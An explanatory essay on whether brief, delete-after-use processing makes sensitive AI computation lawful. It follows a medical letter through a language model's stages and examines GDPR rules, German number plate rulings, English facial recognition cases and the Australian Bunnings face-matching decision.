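# Does ephemeral processing make sensitive AI computation acceptable?

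## What an AI system computes, keeps and puts out, and what the law calls processing

Ephemeral processing, which regulators also call transient processing, is computing on data that the system should discard as soon as the task is done. For example, a shop camera compares a customer's face with a list of banned people and deletes the image if nothing matches. A website estimates a visitor's age from a selfie and then deletes it. A language model works out from a letter that its writer is ill and uses that fact to draft a reply. If such systems work as promised, nobody can look up the data afterwards.

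Whether ephemeral processing makes sensitive AI computation acceptable is still disputed in privacy law, partly because legislators have to decide which event triggers a rule. It could be the computation itself, however brief. It could be retention, which means keeping the data, or anything from which someone could recover it, after the task is done. Or it could be the output, which means any answer, alert, score, decision or action that leaves the system.

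### One request, followed through a language model

Suppose a user pastes a doctor's letter into a chatbot. The letter contains her name, a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis and a recommendation of two weeks' rest. She asks for a polite email that tells her employer she will be away but doesn't mention the illness.

The text reaches the provider's servers, where software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed list. A 300-word letter becomes roughly 400 tokens. Anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into the letter, so this step doesn't conceal the letter's contents.

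The model then converts each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every row and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the row for "sclerosis" comes to depend on the words before it. These intermediate numbers are called activations, or hidden states. With 60 layers and rows of 8,000 numbers (round figures, for illustration), the 400-token letter alone produces 400 × 60 × 8,000, or 192 million, of them. They look meaningless to a person, but researchers can sometimes recover the original text from them. The diagnosis affects the computation even though the email will never mention it, because the model has to distinguish the illness from the rest of the letter to leave it out.

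The model produces the email one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid processing the whole letter again for every token, the server stores two rows of numbers per token at each layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache. Some providers keep this cache after sending the answer, because a follow-up such as "make it shorter" begins with the same text and reusing the cache saves computation. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the answer, and that text may well name the illness.

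Copies of the letter can also be stored elsewhere. Providers log requests to catch abuse. Some chatbots save short notes about a user for later conversations, and some providers train future models on past chats, depending on the user's settings. The lifetimes below are typical but vary widely by provider, product and contract.

| Stage | What exists | Roughly how long | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
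| Input text | The letter and the request | Seconds in working memory; in the chat history, until the user deletes it | The user; the provider's authorised staff |
| Tokens | The same text as a list of numbers | Seconds | Anyone with access to the server and the token list |
| Activations | Millions of intermediate numbers | Usually milliseconds, until new numbers overwrite them | Nobody in normal running; an engineer with deep access could copy them |
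| KV cache | Keys and values for every token so far | Seconds; minutes to about a day where the provider reuses it | As for activations, with more time to do it |
| Answer | The email | As long as the user, or her employer, keeps it | The user, the employer, the provider |
| Abuse-monitoring log | A copy of request and answer, often with safety scores | Often about 30 days, longer for flagged cases | Automated filters, human reviewers, a court that orders disclosure |
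| Saved memory | A note such as "has MS, on sick leave" | Until the user or provider deletes it | The user and the provider; later chats draw on it |
| Later training | A copy in a training set, and small changes to the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training | Months or years | Staff who handle the data; possibly strangers, if the model reproduces it |

A provider could truthfully tell this user that the model's internal numbers were gone within a second, even if a readable copy of her letter stayed in a log for a month. A promise of ephemerality protects data only at the stages it covers. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, a commitment not to keep prompts or answers after responding. This removes the log but doesn't necessarily cover the cache. The cache is harder to classify because it exists to finish a computation but becomes a form of retention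 once the provider holds it for the next request.

### What counts as processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 4(2), in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines processing broadly as "any operation or set of operations" on such data. Its examples include collection, storage, consultation, use, erasure and destruction. The definition sets no minimum duration, and storage is only one of the examples. A company that deletes a face image is also processing it.

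The UK kept a near-identical law after Brexit. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on biometric recognition (ICO, 2024) that an organisation is processing personal information even if it deletes the information quickly. Data protection duties apply even when the information exists for only a fraction of a second, though such brief processing can help the organisation show that it complies with the principles of data minimisation, storage limitation and security.

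In one of the ICO's examples, an employee tries to unlock a work device with her face, the comparison fails, and she types a PIN instead. The system has still processed her biometric data to identify her.

The guidance doesn't cover the separate legal regimes for law enforcement and the security services, or systems that sort people into categories, for which the ICO planned separate guidance by the end of 2024. But the answer about quick deletion depends on the general meaning of processing, not on anything specific to faces, so it should also apply to a pasted letter.

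Werner (2024) updated *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition* in February 2026 to report that the guidance remained in force but was under formal review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In July 2026, the web version of the ICO's chapter, *Key data protection concepts*, still contained the passage unchanged, below a notice that all the Act's data protection provisions had taken effect.

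Processing that falls under the GDPR can still be lawful. Most of the regulation sets conditions for processing, and two of the principles in Article 5 bear directly on ephemeral systems. Data minimisation limits processing to what a purpose requires. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* explains that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should keep storage to a strict minimum. Storage limitation, as reproduced in the Maltese regulator IDPC's *Data Protection Principles*, allows organisations to keep data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics.

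An ephemeral system largely meets the storage limitation principle by design. Minimisation is harder to meet because it also requires the computation itself to be necessary. Processing the doctor's letter was necessary because the user asked for an email that the model could not write without it. The log needs its own justification, such as preventing abuse, and so does the saved note.

### Facts that nobody stated

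Article 9 forbids the processing of special category data unless an exception applies, the best known being explicit consent. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?*, a law firm's commentary, lists the categories: data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone uniquely; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A diagnosis plainly qualifies, but it is harder to decide whether data qualify when no one has written the sensitive fact down and a machine or a person could work it out.

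The EU's highest court faced that problem in case C-184/20, which did not involve AI. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, and the state ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including information about the declarant's partner. One director, whom the commission had found in breach for not filing a declaration, objected in court to the publication. A reader can often infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

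The wording of Article 9 partly supported the Lithuanian side's argument. The article refers to data "revealing" ethnicity, politics or religion, but to data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The CJEU rejected this distinction in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). It pointed out that the GDPR's definition of health data includes data that "reveal" a person's health status, and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive matters extra protection. It held that data liable to disclose sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction, count as special category data when an authority publishes them online.

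How much this means for a short-lived computation is open to argument. The formal ruling concerns publication to an unlimited audience, and the judges relied on the size of that audience when they assessed proportionality, the legal test of whether a purpose justifies an intrusion, given how serious the intrusion is and what alternatives exist. The factors they listed included the sensitivity of the data, the number of people with access and the means of access. An inference that exists for milliseconds and that no person sees scores very low on the last two. However, the reasoning on Article 9 refers to processing in general, with no exception for processing that nobody sees.

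The UK regulator, the ICO, uses a different test for biometric data. Whether an inferred ethnicity or health condition counts as special category data depends on whether the organisation intends to infer it. EU court judgments from after Brexit do not bind UK courts, so the two approaches can coexist. The difference matters for general-purpose models because chatbot providers seldom set out to learn who is ill. Under an intent test, most of what a model picks up incidentally would stay outside the special categories, though much of it could be included under a test of what the data are liable to reveal.

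Taken to its limit, the broader test could cover all personal data. If a good enough model can infer religion from a shopping list, every shopping list is special category data, and the category no longer distinguishes sensitive data from the rest. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reject the resulting urge to give up on data categories, which they call "privacy nihilism". They argue that many claims about what AI can infer depend on forcing a complex trait to fit data that represent it badly. They still accept that AI inference weakens any rule based on the type of data alone. Their preferred approach, contextual integrity, also considers who passes the information to whom and for what purpose. Under this approach, a patient giving her diagnosis to a drafting tool differs from her employer receiving the same diagnosis.

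### Three places to put a rule

A computation rule applies to what a system works out, whatever happens to the result. The argument for such a rule is that an inference no system makes cannot leak or mislead a manager, and the person concerned does not have to trust a deletion she cannot check. Computation can also cause harm without a leak, because people who know that a camera checks every face may avoid a street or a protest even if the operator deletes every image.

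A retention rule applies to what the system keeps. Data can be stolen, obtained by court order or reused for a new purpose only while the system still has it. The rule still allows useful momentary computation, including the computation a system uses to avoid mentioning an illness in an email.

An output rule applies to what leaves the system. Its supporters can argue that people are mostly harmed by what reaches them or someone with power over them, such as an alert on a guard's phone or a score on a lender's screen. Outsiders can also test compliance without access to the provider's servers. For example, an auditor could submit a thousand doctors' letters and count the resulting emails that name the illness. Outsiders have no comparable test for activations or deletion.

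A strict ban on computing health facts would block the request from the user with the doctor's letter, unless the ban had an exception for consent. A retention rule would allow the request but restrict keeping the log and the saved note. An output rule would apply only if the email mentioned multiple sclerosis.

Lawmakers can combine limits on what an AI system computes, keeps and puts out, and the EU is now drafting a provision that does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. A document from the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026), reproduces the proposed Article 9(5), which covers special category data that enter AI development unintentionally. Companies would first have to take measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing such data. If they still found some in a data set or in the model itself, they would have to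 remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The Commission had in mind data that a model has memorised and whose removal "would require re-engineering the AI system or AI model", according to a passage that Pinsent Masons quote.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council keeps the same sequence for sensitive data: no deliberate collection, then deletion, then a block on outputs where deletion is technically impossible. The Council would let companies use ordinary personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Companies would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to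 object. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that the Council would leave the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged, while the Commission wants to narrow it. None of this is law yet. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can the three institutions start to negotiate a final text.

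## German number plate checks: why deleting every no-match stopped being enough

German police use roadside cameras to check passing number plates against their records. Almost every plate is a no-match, meaning that the police are not looking for it, and the system deletes it at once. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this brief check did not affect the rights of the drivers it cleared. The court reversed that position in 2018, although the cameras still worked in much the same way.

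Both rulings concern the right to informational self-determination, broadly a person's right to decide who may collect and use their personal data. German lawyers call a state restriction of such a right an "interference". An interference is lawful only if a sufficiently clear statute permits it and it is proportionate. Without an interference, the state doesn't have to justify its actions, and the person has nothing to challenge in court.

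### From the camera to the officer's screen

The 2018 case came from Bavaria. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition pursuant to the Bavarian Police Act* (2019), a summary of the ruling, the police there worked in four steps:

1. They set up a separate database for each operation, containing only the plates relevant to its purpose.
2. A concealed reader recorded the plate of every passing vehicle, with the place, date, time and direction of travel.
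3. Software compared each plate with the database. If it found no match, it deleted the plate and the other details automatically.
4. If it found a match, an officer compared the camera image with the database entry on a screen. Sometimes the software had misread the plate, and the officer then deleted the record by hand. If the match was correct, the police kept the data and could take action.

Reading and comparing a plate took a split second. A driver who wasn't on the list would normally never learn of the check.

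### The 2008 test

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) concerned earlier police laws in two other states. It found no interference with a driver's rights if the police compared the plate promptly and found no match. This held only if the law and the technology ensured that the data stayed anonymous and were deleted immediately, leaving no trace and no way to connect them with the driver. An interference began when the police stored a plate and could base further measures on it, which mainly happened after a match. In effect, the court decided whose rights were at stake by looking at whether the police kept the data.

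The court still declared both laws void. Neither specified what could prompt a check or what the police could use it for, and the police compared plates with records that could grow without any clear limit. The laws might even have let the police add people under observation to those records and so track where those people drove.

A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria later asked the administrative courts to stop Bavaria from recording his plate. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court held that a no-match did not affect his rights. A misread could, but the court thought the law justified it. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court held that even a misread did not affect his rights, because an officer looks at a misread plate only to delete it. A correct match was impossible because his plate was not in any police record. Since he had no rights at stake, the court did not examine whether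 the Bavarian law was constitutional. On that view, drivers whose plates were not in police records, who made up nearly all the traffic, could not get the courts to review the checks.

### The 2018 reasoning

The driver took his case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided it on 18 December 2018 (*Automatic number plate recognition II*, 1 BvR 142/15). The judges first answered the objection that number plates are public and reveal little, saying that the police can trace a plate to its owner's name and address, and that with modern data processing "there simply is no insignificant personal data".

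They then said that collecting data becomes an interference when the authority's interest in the data is specific enough that the people concerned count as directly affected.

A plate check meets this "specific interest" test for every vehicle. The police want to know whether each passing car is on their list, and they can only find out by reading its plate, so the check deliberately includes innocent drivers. The judges did not think automation made this less serious, because it lets the police check far more people than officers could by hand.

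The strongest opposing argument was that a no-match has no consequences for the driver. The judges accepted this, but reasoned that the state has checked the driver whatever the result, since the driver may continue unhindered only if the police records contain nothing relevant about them. They held that the check itself, and not just its consequences, reduces people's freedom, because people in a free society should be able to move around without the state arbitrarily registering them, without having to prove that they are law-abiding and without constantly feeling watched.

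A doorman who compares every guest's name with a list of banned people has checked every guest, even if he forgets each name immediately. How long he remembers the names affects what can go wrong later. The court's reasoning also doesn't depend on how long the check takes, which makes it relevant to the Australian Bunnings case, where shops matched faces in 4.17 milliseconds.

The appeal to feeling watched is less convincing, because someone who never learns of a covert check can't feel watched by it. The court answered that not knowing spares drivers the inconvenience, but the police have still checked them, and such checks affect society as a whole. The judges voted five to two that a no-match is an interference.

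### Accidental capture and speed cameras

The court kept an earlier exception, under which there is no interference if a system captures data unintentionally and for purely technical reasons, then deletes them immediately, anonymously and without a trace, and the authority has no interest in knowing them. The exception goes back to a 1999 judgment on the foreign intelligence service, whose equipment also picked up calls between two German lines while intercepting international traffic.

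In 2008, immediate, anonymous and traceless deletion was enough if the check found no match. The exception still requires such deletion, but the authority must now also have no interest in the data. A plate check can fail this condition even when the deletion is perfect, because the police wanted to check the plate.

The judges also distinguished plate checks from speed cameras. A speed camera measures every car's speed but records a plate only if the car is speeding, so it collects no personal data about anyone else. The difference is partly in the order of the steps, because a speed camera can detect the offence before it identifies the car, whereas a plate reader has to identify the car to find out whether the police want it. Engineers could sometimes design other systems to identify people only after finding a reason to.

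A second difference was that speed checks target a risky activity, and people who take part in it have a special responsibility towards others. The judges thought this could justify checks without a specific reason, and might also justify plate checks for uninsured vehicles.

The exception is harder to apply to a system that processes data for one purpose and infers something sensitive in the process. The case resembles the accidentally intercepted calls if the operator has no interest in the sensitive fact and it leaves no trace, but it resembles the plate check if the operator wants to use the fact. For private companies this is only an analogy, since German fundamental rights primarily bind the state.

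### What quick deletion was still worth

Deletion mattered again when the court assessed how serious the interference was. The judges wrote that the interference's weight was "significantly lessened" because the comparison took seconds and the system deleted no-matches before anyone learned of them. They also considered it less serious because plates are visible to everyone and identify people only indirectly, and because most drivers suffered no direct harm.

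Other features made the interference more serious. The checks were covert, they could affect practically anyone, and most of the people checked had given the police no reason to check them. Overall, the judges concluded that the interference had considerable weight, and they set conditions to match:

- The police need an objective reason for each check, such as a specific danger or factual evidence that offenders use a particular place. A general wish to find wanted people is not enough.
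- The check must protect something of at least considerable weight. Life, physical safety, liberty and the security of the state qualify, and so can valuable property.
- The police may compare plates only with records relevant to the purpose of that check.
- They may not cover an unlimited area, and they must document their reasons.

Bavaria's law met only some of these conditions. It allowed checks to avert any danger, however minor the interest at stake. It allowed random searches for cross-border crime on major transit routes throughout the state, without a clear link to the border. It did not require the police to document their reasons, and it let them reuse hits for other purposes even if those purposes were not weighty enough. The court also held that Bavaria had no power to authorise checks against illegal border crossing, because only the federal parliament can legislate on border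 protection.

The court upheld much of the system. It accepted checks at dangerous places, near endangered buildings, at police checkpoints and within 30 kilometres of the border, though it read some of these powers narrowly. It let most of the defective provisions stay in force until the end of 2019 at the latest, to give Bavaria time to replace them.

Better deletion would not have fixed the main defects, which concerned why and where the police checked people and what they did with hits. The same was true in a companion case. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions of the Länder Baden-Württemberg and Hesse on automatic number plate recognition* (2019), police in those two states compared plates with the same records in every operation, whatever its purpose. The court held that they had to select the relevant records each time. Under the 2008 test, a driver with a clean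 record would have struggled to get a court to consider these defects.

### If no human ever sees the data

Some people argue that no justification is needed when only a machine processes the data. In 2005 Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, used this argument in the *Washington Post* to defend large-scale screening of Americans' communications. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", a passage that the privacy blog TeachPrivacy quotes and criticises. He reasoned that a computer is not sentient, and that its first search, for things like names and phone numbers, protects privacy by keeping most private data from human readers.

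The philosopher Kevin Macnish offers a more careful version in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2016). On the control account of privacy, people lose privacy when they lose control of their information. On the access account, which Macnish defends, they lose it only when someone actually accesses the information. He imagines leaving his diary in a café and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. If she hasn't opened it, he has lost control of the diary but has lost no privacy. He draws the same conclusion about messages that intelligence agencies collect but never read.

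Julie Inness, who defends the control account, objects that the access account treats real violations of privacy as mere threats to it. One of her examples is a woman who drags a friend into a closet so that an eavesdropper can't hear them. Inness thinks the eavesdropper has already invaded their privacy by forcing them to hide. Macnish replies that the conversation stayed private, although the eavesdropper may still have wronged them.

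On Macnish's account, a driver whose plate produces no match loses no privacy, but he thinks unread data can still cause harm. The stranger in the café could blackmail him without opening his diary, because he can't tell whether she has read it. Whoever holds the information also decides whether to use it, and may benefit while the owner is harmed. If the state holds the data, people who can't tell whether officials have read it may act as if they had, for example by staying away from a demonstration.

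These harms are much smaller when a system really deletes the data immediately, so Macnish's argument about risk supports strict limits on retention more than limits on the check itself.

The German court's argument applies whether or not a person reads the data. A plate check sorts drivers into those the police leave alone and those they may stop, and a machine can do that sorting. Even if Posner is right that a machine cannot invade privacy, the state would still need a reason to check everyone who drives past. The court did accept part of the opposing argument when it counted the absence of human readers in the system's favour.

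The type of machine matters too. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, argues that a more intelligent eavesdropper, human or machine, can pick out more information and subtler information. Posner had in mind a filter that looked for names, addresses and phone numbers. A current language model could flag messages that suggest an illness or political opinion the sender never stated. An officer who sees only those alerts would read fewer messages than before but could learn more about the people who wrote them.

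### Live facial recognition in England and Wales

The English Court of Appeal considered a similar system in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles at public events. Software measured each face, compared it with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and alerted an officer if the similarity score passed a threshold. It could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned about 500,000 over some 50 deployments. It deleted no-match faces and their measurements immediately, but the police kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

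The police argued that they were processing personal data only about people on the watchlist, because they couldn't name anyone else. The lower court rejected this because the software singled out each face from all the others. It also held that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, applies even if the police process biometric data only for a moment. On this point the English position was close to Germany's in 2018.

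The Court of Appeal ruled against the police because their policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable* (Tomlinson, 2020) adds that the police had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment or complied with their equality duty. The judges described the almost instantaneous deletion of no-matches, without anyone observing them, as "crucial". They hoped the rules would require this deletion, rather than leaving it to a description in a policy document.

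The two courts differed over whether small intrusions add up across many people. Edward Bridges, the campaigner who brought the case, argued that the judges should consider the combined effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal refused, reasoning that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because others experience it too. The German judges, however, treated the large number of people affected as an aggravating factor. This difference could decide a case about a system that scans millions of people and deletes almost everything, because the effect on any one person will nearly always look trivial.

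The newest English ruling did not resolve that disagreement. In April 2026 the High Court considered the London police's current policy, under which the system also deletes no-matches immediately, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, and did not ask the court to decide whether the scanning was proportionate. The police won on both grounds, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

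One claimant, Shaun Thompson, was harmed in a way that deleting no-matches can't prevent. In February 2024 the system matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

Police use of live facial recognition is growing. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

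### Later rulings in Germany and Austria

When the academic chapter *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* was written, the German court had not applied its 2018 test in a case about live facial recognition. The chapter argues that the plate ruling applies to faces with even greater force. The ruling gives this argument some support, because the judges treated it as a mitigating factor that the cameras read number plates and not "highly personal features" such as faces.

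In December 2019, the Austrian Constitutional Court (2019) struck down provisions on automatic plate recognition. It accepted that the technology could be suitable for fighting crime and terrorism but found that the law went too far.

In February 2023, the German court ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg use software to search and link data they already held. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that the court allowed such analysis in principle, subject to restrictions, and that Bavaria planned to write those restrictions into the law for its own new system. The judges treated the analysis as an interference separate from the original collection, because linking old records can produce new knowledge about people. Police must therefore justify the analysis even when they hold all the data lawfully.

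Keeping data needs its own justification too. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024) concerns a shared police database, not number plates. The law let the police store basic details about people merely because they had been suspects in a criminal case. The court held that the police may store the data as a precaution only if facts indicate that the person is likely to have a relevant link to future crimes, and that the law must set suitable time limits.

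## Bunnings: face matching that lasted 4.17 milliseconds

Shops use match-and-delete systems too. From November 2018 to November 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings scanned the face of every visitor to about 60 of its stores and compared it with the faces of people it considered a threat. If the system found no match, it deleted the face data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

Australia's Privacy Commissioner decided in 2024 that this was unlawful. Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews decisions by government bodies. On 4 February 2026, the tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that Bunnings had collected sensitive data about everyone who walked in, including people whose faces did not match. But it held that Bunnings did not need their consent, partly because of the quick deletion.

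### From the entrance to the alert

According to Gadens' *Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology found to breach the Privacy Act*, a law firm's note on the 2024 decision, the system worked like this:

1. Cameras filmed people entering and leaving, and a server split the footage into still images.
2. A filter picked out the images that contained a human face.
3. Software measured points on each face and produced a "vector set", a list of numbers describing it.
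4. The server compared the vector set with those of the people on Bunnings' list. If it found a match, it stored the information and raised an alert. Otherwise it deleted the data.

Mallesons' *Proceed with caution* adds that the matching took place in the random-access memory (RAM) of the store's own server, and that alerts went to a small group of staff. RAM is short-term memory that holds whatever a program is working on. Steenkamp, Azzopardi and Banskota (2024) point out in *Using facial recognition technology* that the 4.17 milliseconds is Bunnings' own figure.

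The list held images of hundreds of people, according to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*. Bunnings added people for violence or threats, organised theft or fraud, and serious individual thefts. It did not need a conviction, and Gadens says suspicion was enough for violence and organised crime.

The Commissioner's office counted 63 stores and the tribunal counted 62. Pointon Partners' *To scan or not to scan* describes a two-month trial in one store before Bunnings extended the system to 62 stores, which may explain the difference.

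### The Commissioner's decision in 2024

Few customers knew about this until the consumer group CHOICE exposed it in 2022. According to CHOICE's *OAIC finding against Bunnings*, Bunnings announced in July of that year that it would stop using the technology while the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) investigated. Carly Kind is the OAIC's Privacy Commissioner.

Kind found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent, probably from hundreds of thousands of people. She accepted that the company meant well and had a real problem with violence. But in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" available because it interfered with the privacy of everyone who came in, not just high-risk individuals.

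She also doubted that it achieved enough to justify this. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind explained that a system built to spot repeat offenders addressed only a small portion of the threats the stores faced, and that a mask or balaclava could defeat it. She ordered Bunnings not to resume the practice, to publish a statement about it and, after one year, to destroy the data it still held.

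### Whether Bunnings had collected anything

Under Australia's Privacy Act, Bunnings could argue that it had not collected faces that it never put in a record. The Australian rules at issue apply when an organisation "collects" information, which the Act defines as collecting it for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication. The same argument would be hard to make under the GDPR, which covers any operation on personal data.

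Sparke Helmore's *Bunnings' use of facial recognition* sets out several arguments Bunnings made that it had not collected unmatched faces. Bunnings argued that the cameras belonged to a separate CCTV system, so the facial recognition system had not collected the images. It described making and comparing vectors as steps towards deciding whether to collect anything. The system discarded unmatched faces without writing them to a permanent record, so Bunnings said it had handled them only to exclude them from one.

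This position is reasonable in everyday speech. Someone who sorts through a pile of post to find their own letters hasn't "collected" the neighbours' letters, even though they held each one for a moment.

The tribunal rejected all of it. The cameras were part of the recognition system because the software made its vectors from their images. Creating information about a person is one way of collecting it. The matching required the faces and vectors to be in RAM, so the system had included them in a record, however briefly, and the Act sets no minimum time. The OAIC's updated guide for retailers, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), now says that storage in RAM alone is enough.

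This reading prevents a company from avoiding the Act by processing data quickly. Its drawback is that the words "for inclusion in a record" no longer exclude much, because a program has to load data into memory to do anything with it. In practice, the tribunal made the condition apply to almost any computation on data, although the wording suggests a rule about retention.

The parties also disagreed about when facial data becomes sensitive information, the Australian counterpart of special category data. Bunnings accepted that the vectors qualified but argued that the camera images did not, because they could not identify anyone until they were processed. According to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the tribunal followed an earlier ruling on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and held that an image is sensitive if it is collected for biometric identification. The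 Act's definition covers biometric information that "is to be used" for that purpose, so the operator's plans matter as soon as the camera takes the picture, much as they do under the German "specific interest" test.

### Why Bunnings did not need consent

An Australian company normally needs consent to collect sensitive information. Both sides agreed that Bunnings could not practicably get that consent from everyone who entered a store. The tribunal found that two of the Act's exceptions applied, one for unlawful activity and one for serious threats to health or safety. It relied on largely the same evidence for both.

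The unlawful activity exception requires a company to have "reason to suspect" unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business, and to reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary to take appropriate action. The tribunal called the first requirement a "relatively low bar", and Kind had already accepted that Bunnings met it.

The case therefore depended on what Bunnings had believed, which the tribunal learned mainly from the company's national investigations and security manager, and on whether the facts would have led a reasonable person to believe the same. This test is easier to meet than showing that facial recognition really was necessary, although "necessary" still has to mean more than helpful or convenient. To apply it, the tribunal considered how well the system worked, what else Bunnings could have done, and whether the benefits justified the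 intrusion.

On the first point, Bunnings said the system had produced alerts in the "high hundreds", an average of at most about 16 per store across 62 stores for the whole period. The system also could not flag first-time offenders. But Michael West Media's *Crime ‘entitled’ Bunnings to snag shoppers’ facial data* (2026) reports Bunnings' estimate that the top 10% of offenders account for two-thirds of all theft. *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition*, from OHS Reps, a site for workplace safety representatives, notes that the tribunal also accepted that staff are safer approaching a known offender at the entrance than challenging someone already holding stolen goods. On that evidence, a small number of alerts could still prevent some serious incidents.

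Bunnings had already tried ordinary CCTV, covert guards, notices banning individuals and bulletins with offenders' pictures. Experts for both sides agreed it was reasonable to look for new measures against repeat offenders. The tribunal concluded that nothing else could find them as reliably, because only facial recognition could "survey the facial features of nearly every person" who came in.

Commissioner Kind thought scanning everyone made the system disproportionate, but the tribunal thought it made the system impossible to replace. The tribunal's argument about alternatives is sound, but it would favour mass scanning wherever someone wants to find a few people in a crowd, so the limit has to come from proportionality.

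At that stage the deletion counted in Bunnings' favour. The tribunal accepted that scanning customers' faces was a significant intrusion, but noted that the system held non-matching face data for only a few milliseconds, that an attacker was unlikely to access the data, and that nobody could rebuild a face from a vector set. In a passage the OAIC quotes, the tribunal said these features "limited the impact on privacy so as not to be disproportionate" to the benefit of safer stores.

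Deletion can't have been enough by itself, because Kind had considered the same system, with the same 4.17-millisecond matching, and ruled against it. The tribunal used her framework but differed from her on the facts, according to the Law Society Journal's preview, *When is facial recognition technology lawful*. The company's records showed staff in a Bunnings store facing threats or abuse at least every two to three days. Deletion reduced the harm from the system, but Bunnings still needed a problem that serious to outweigh the harm that remained. A retailer that kept every visitor's vectors for a month would have had a much harder case, even with the same crime figures.

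### Where Bunnings lost

The tribunal upheld the rest of Kind's findings. The first notice at the entrances said only that "video surveillance is utilised", and the second did not mention facial recognition either. A poster said the surveillance "may" include facial recognition, but did not tell customers that Bunnings was using it, why, or what would happen if Bunnings did not collect their data.

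The company's privacy policies never mentioned the system. Bunnings argued that mentioning it would have warned offenders, and the tribunal replied that a warning might deter them. Bunnings had taken legal advice, trained staff and restricted access, but it had not formally assessed the privacy risks in writing before it switched the system on. InDaily Queensland's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reports that the managing director, Mike Schneider, accepted the criticism of the signs, processes and policy.

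The argument about collection mattered even though Bunnings won on consent, because a company's duty to notify people arises when it collects their information. If matching in RAM were not collection, Bunnings would have had no duty to notify customers whose faces did not match, and they were nearly all of its customers. The OAIC now states that retailers must take reasonable steps to notify everyone whose face the system captures, including people whose data it deletes at once.

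### Whether other shops can follow

Kind did not appeal. In a statement on the OAIC website, she wrote that the ruling confirmed a "high bar" and that retailers should treat it as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". But Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, fears that the ruling could lead to widespread scanning in shops and other privately owned spaces.

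Much of the reasoning would apply easily to other large retailers. Most can show reason to suspect theft, and any of them can choose software that deletes non-matches in milliseconds. Other features of the case are harder to reproduce. Bunnings' stores are large, with several entrances, and customers can drive into them. They stock axes, drills and screwdrivers that an offender could use as weapons. The company also had detailed records of violence by repeat offenders.

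The OAIC's guide, updated on 29 July 2026, puts its weight on those differences. It advises retailers that:

- scanning everyone is not proportionate for less serious wrongdoing that involves neither violence nor a pattern of repeated misconduct;
- stores with different layouts or crime problems may need separate assessments;
- a retailer should consider any less intrusive measure that would be practical and effective, even if it would not work equally well;
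- a sign at the door does not generally amount to consent.

The guide's advice on less intrusive measures conflicts somewhat with the ruling, in which the tribunal stressed that the alternatives could not achieve "the same outcome". In a dispute over face scanning, the retailer will probably quote the tribunal and the regulator the guide.

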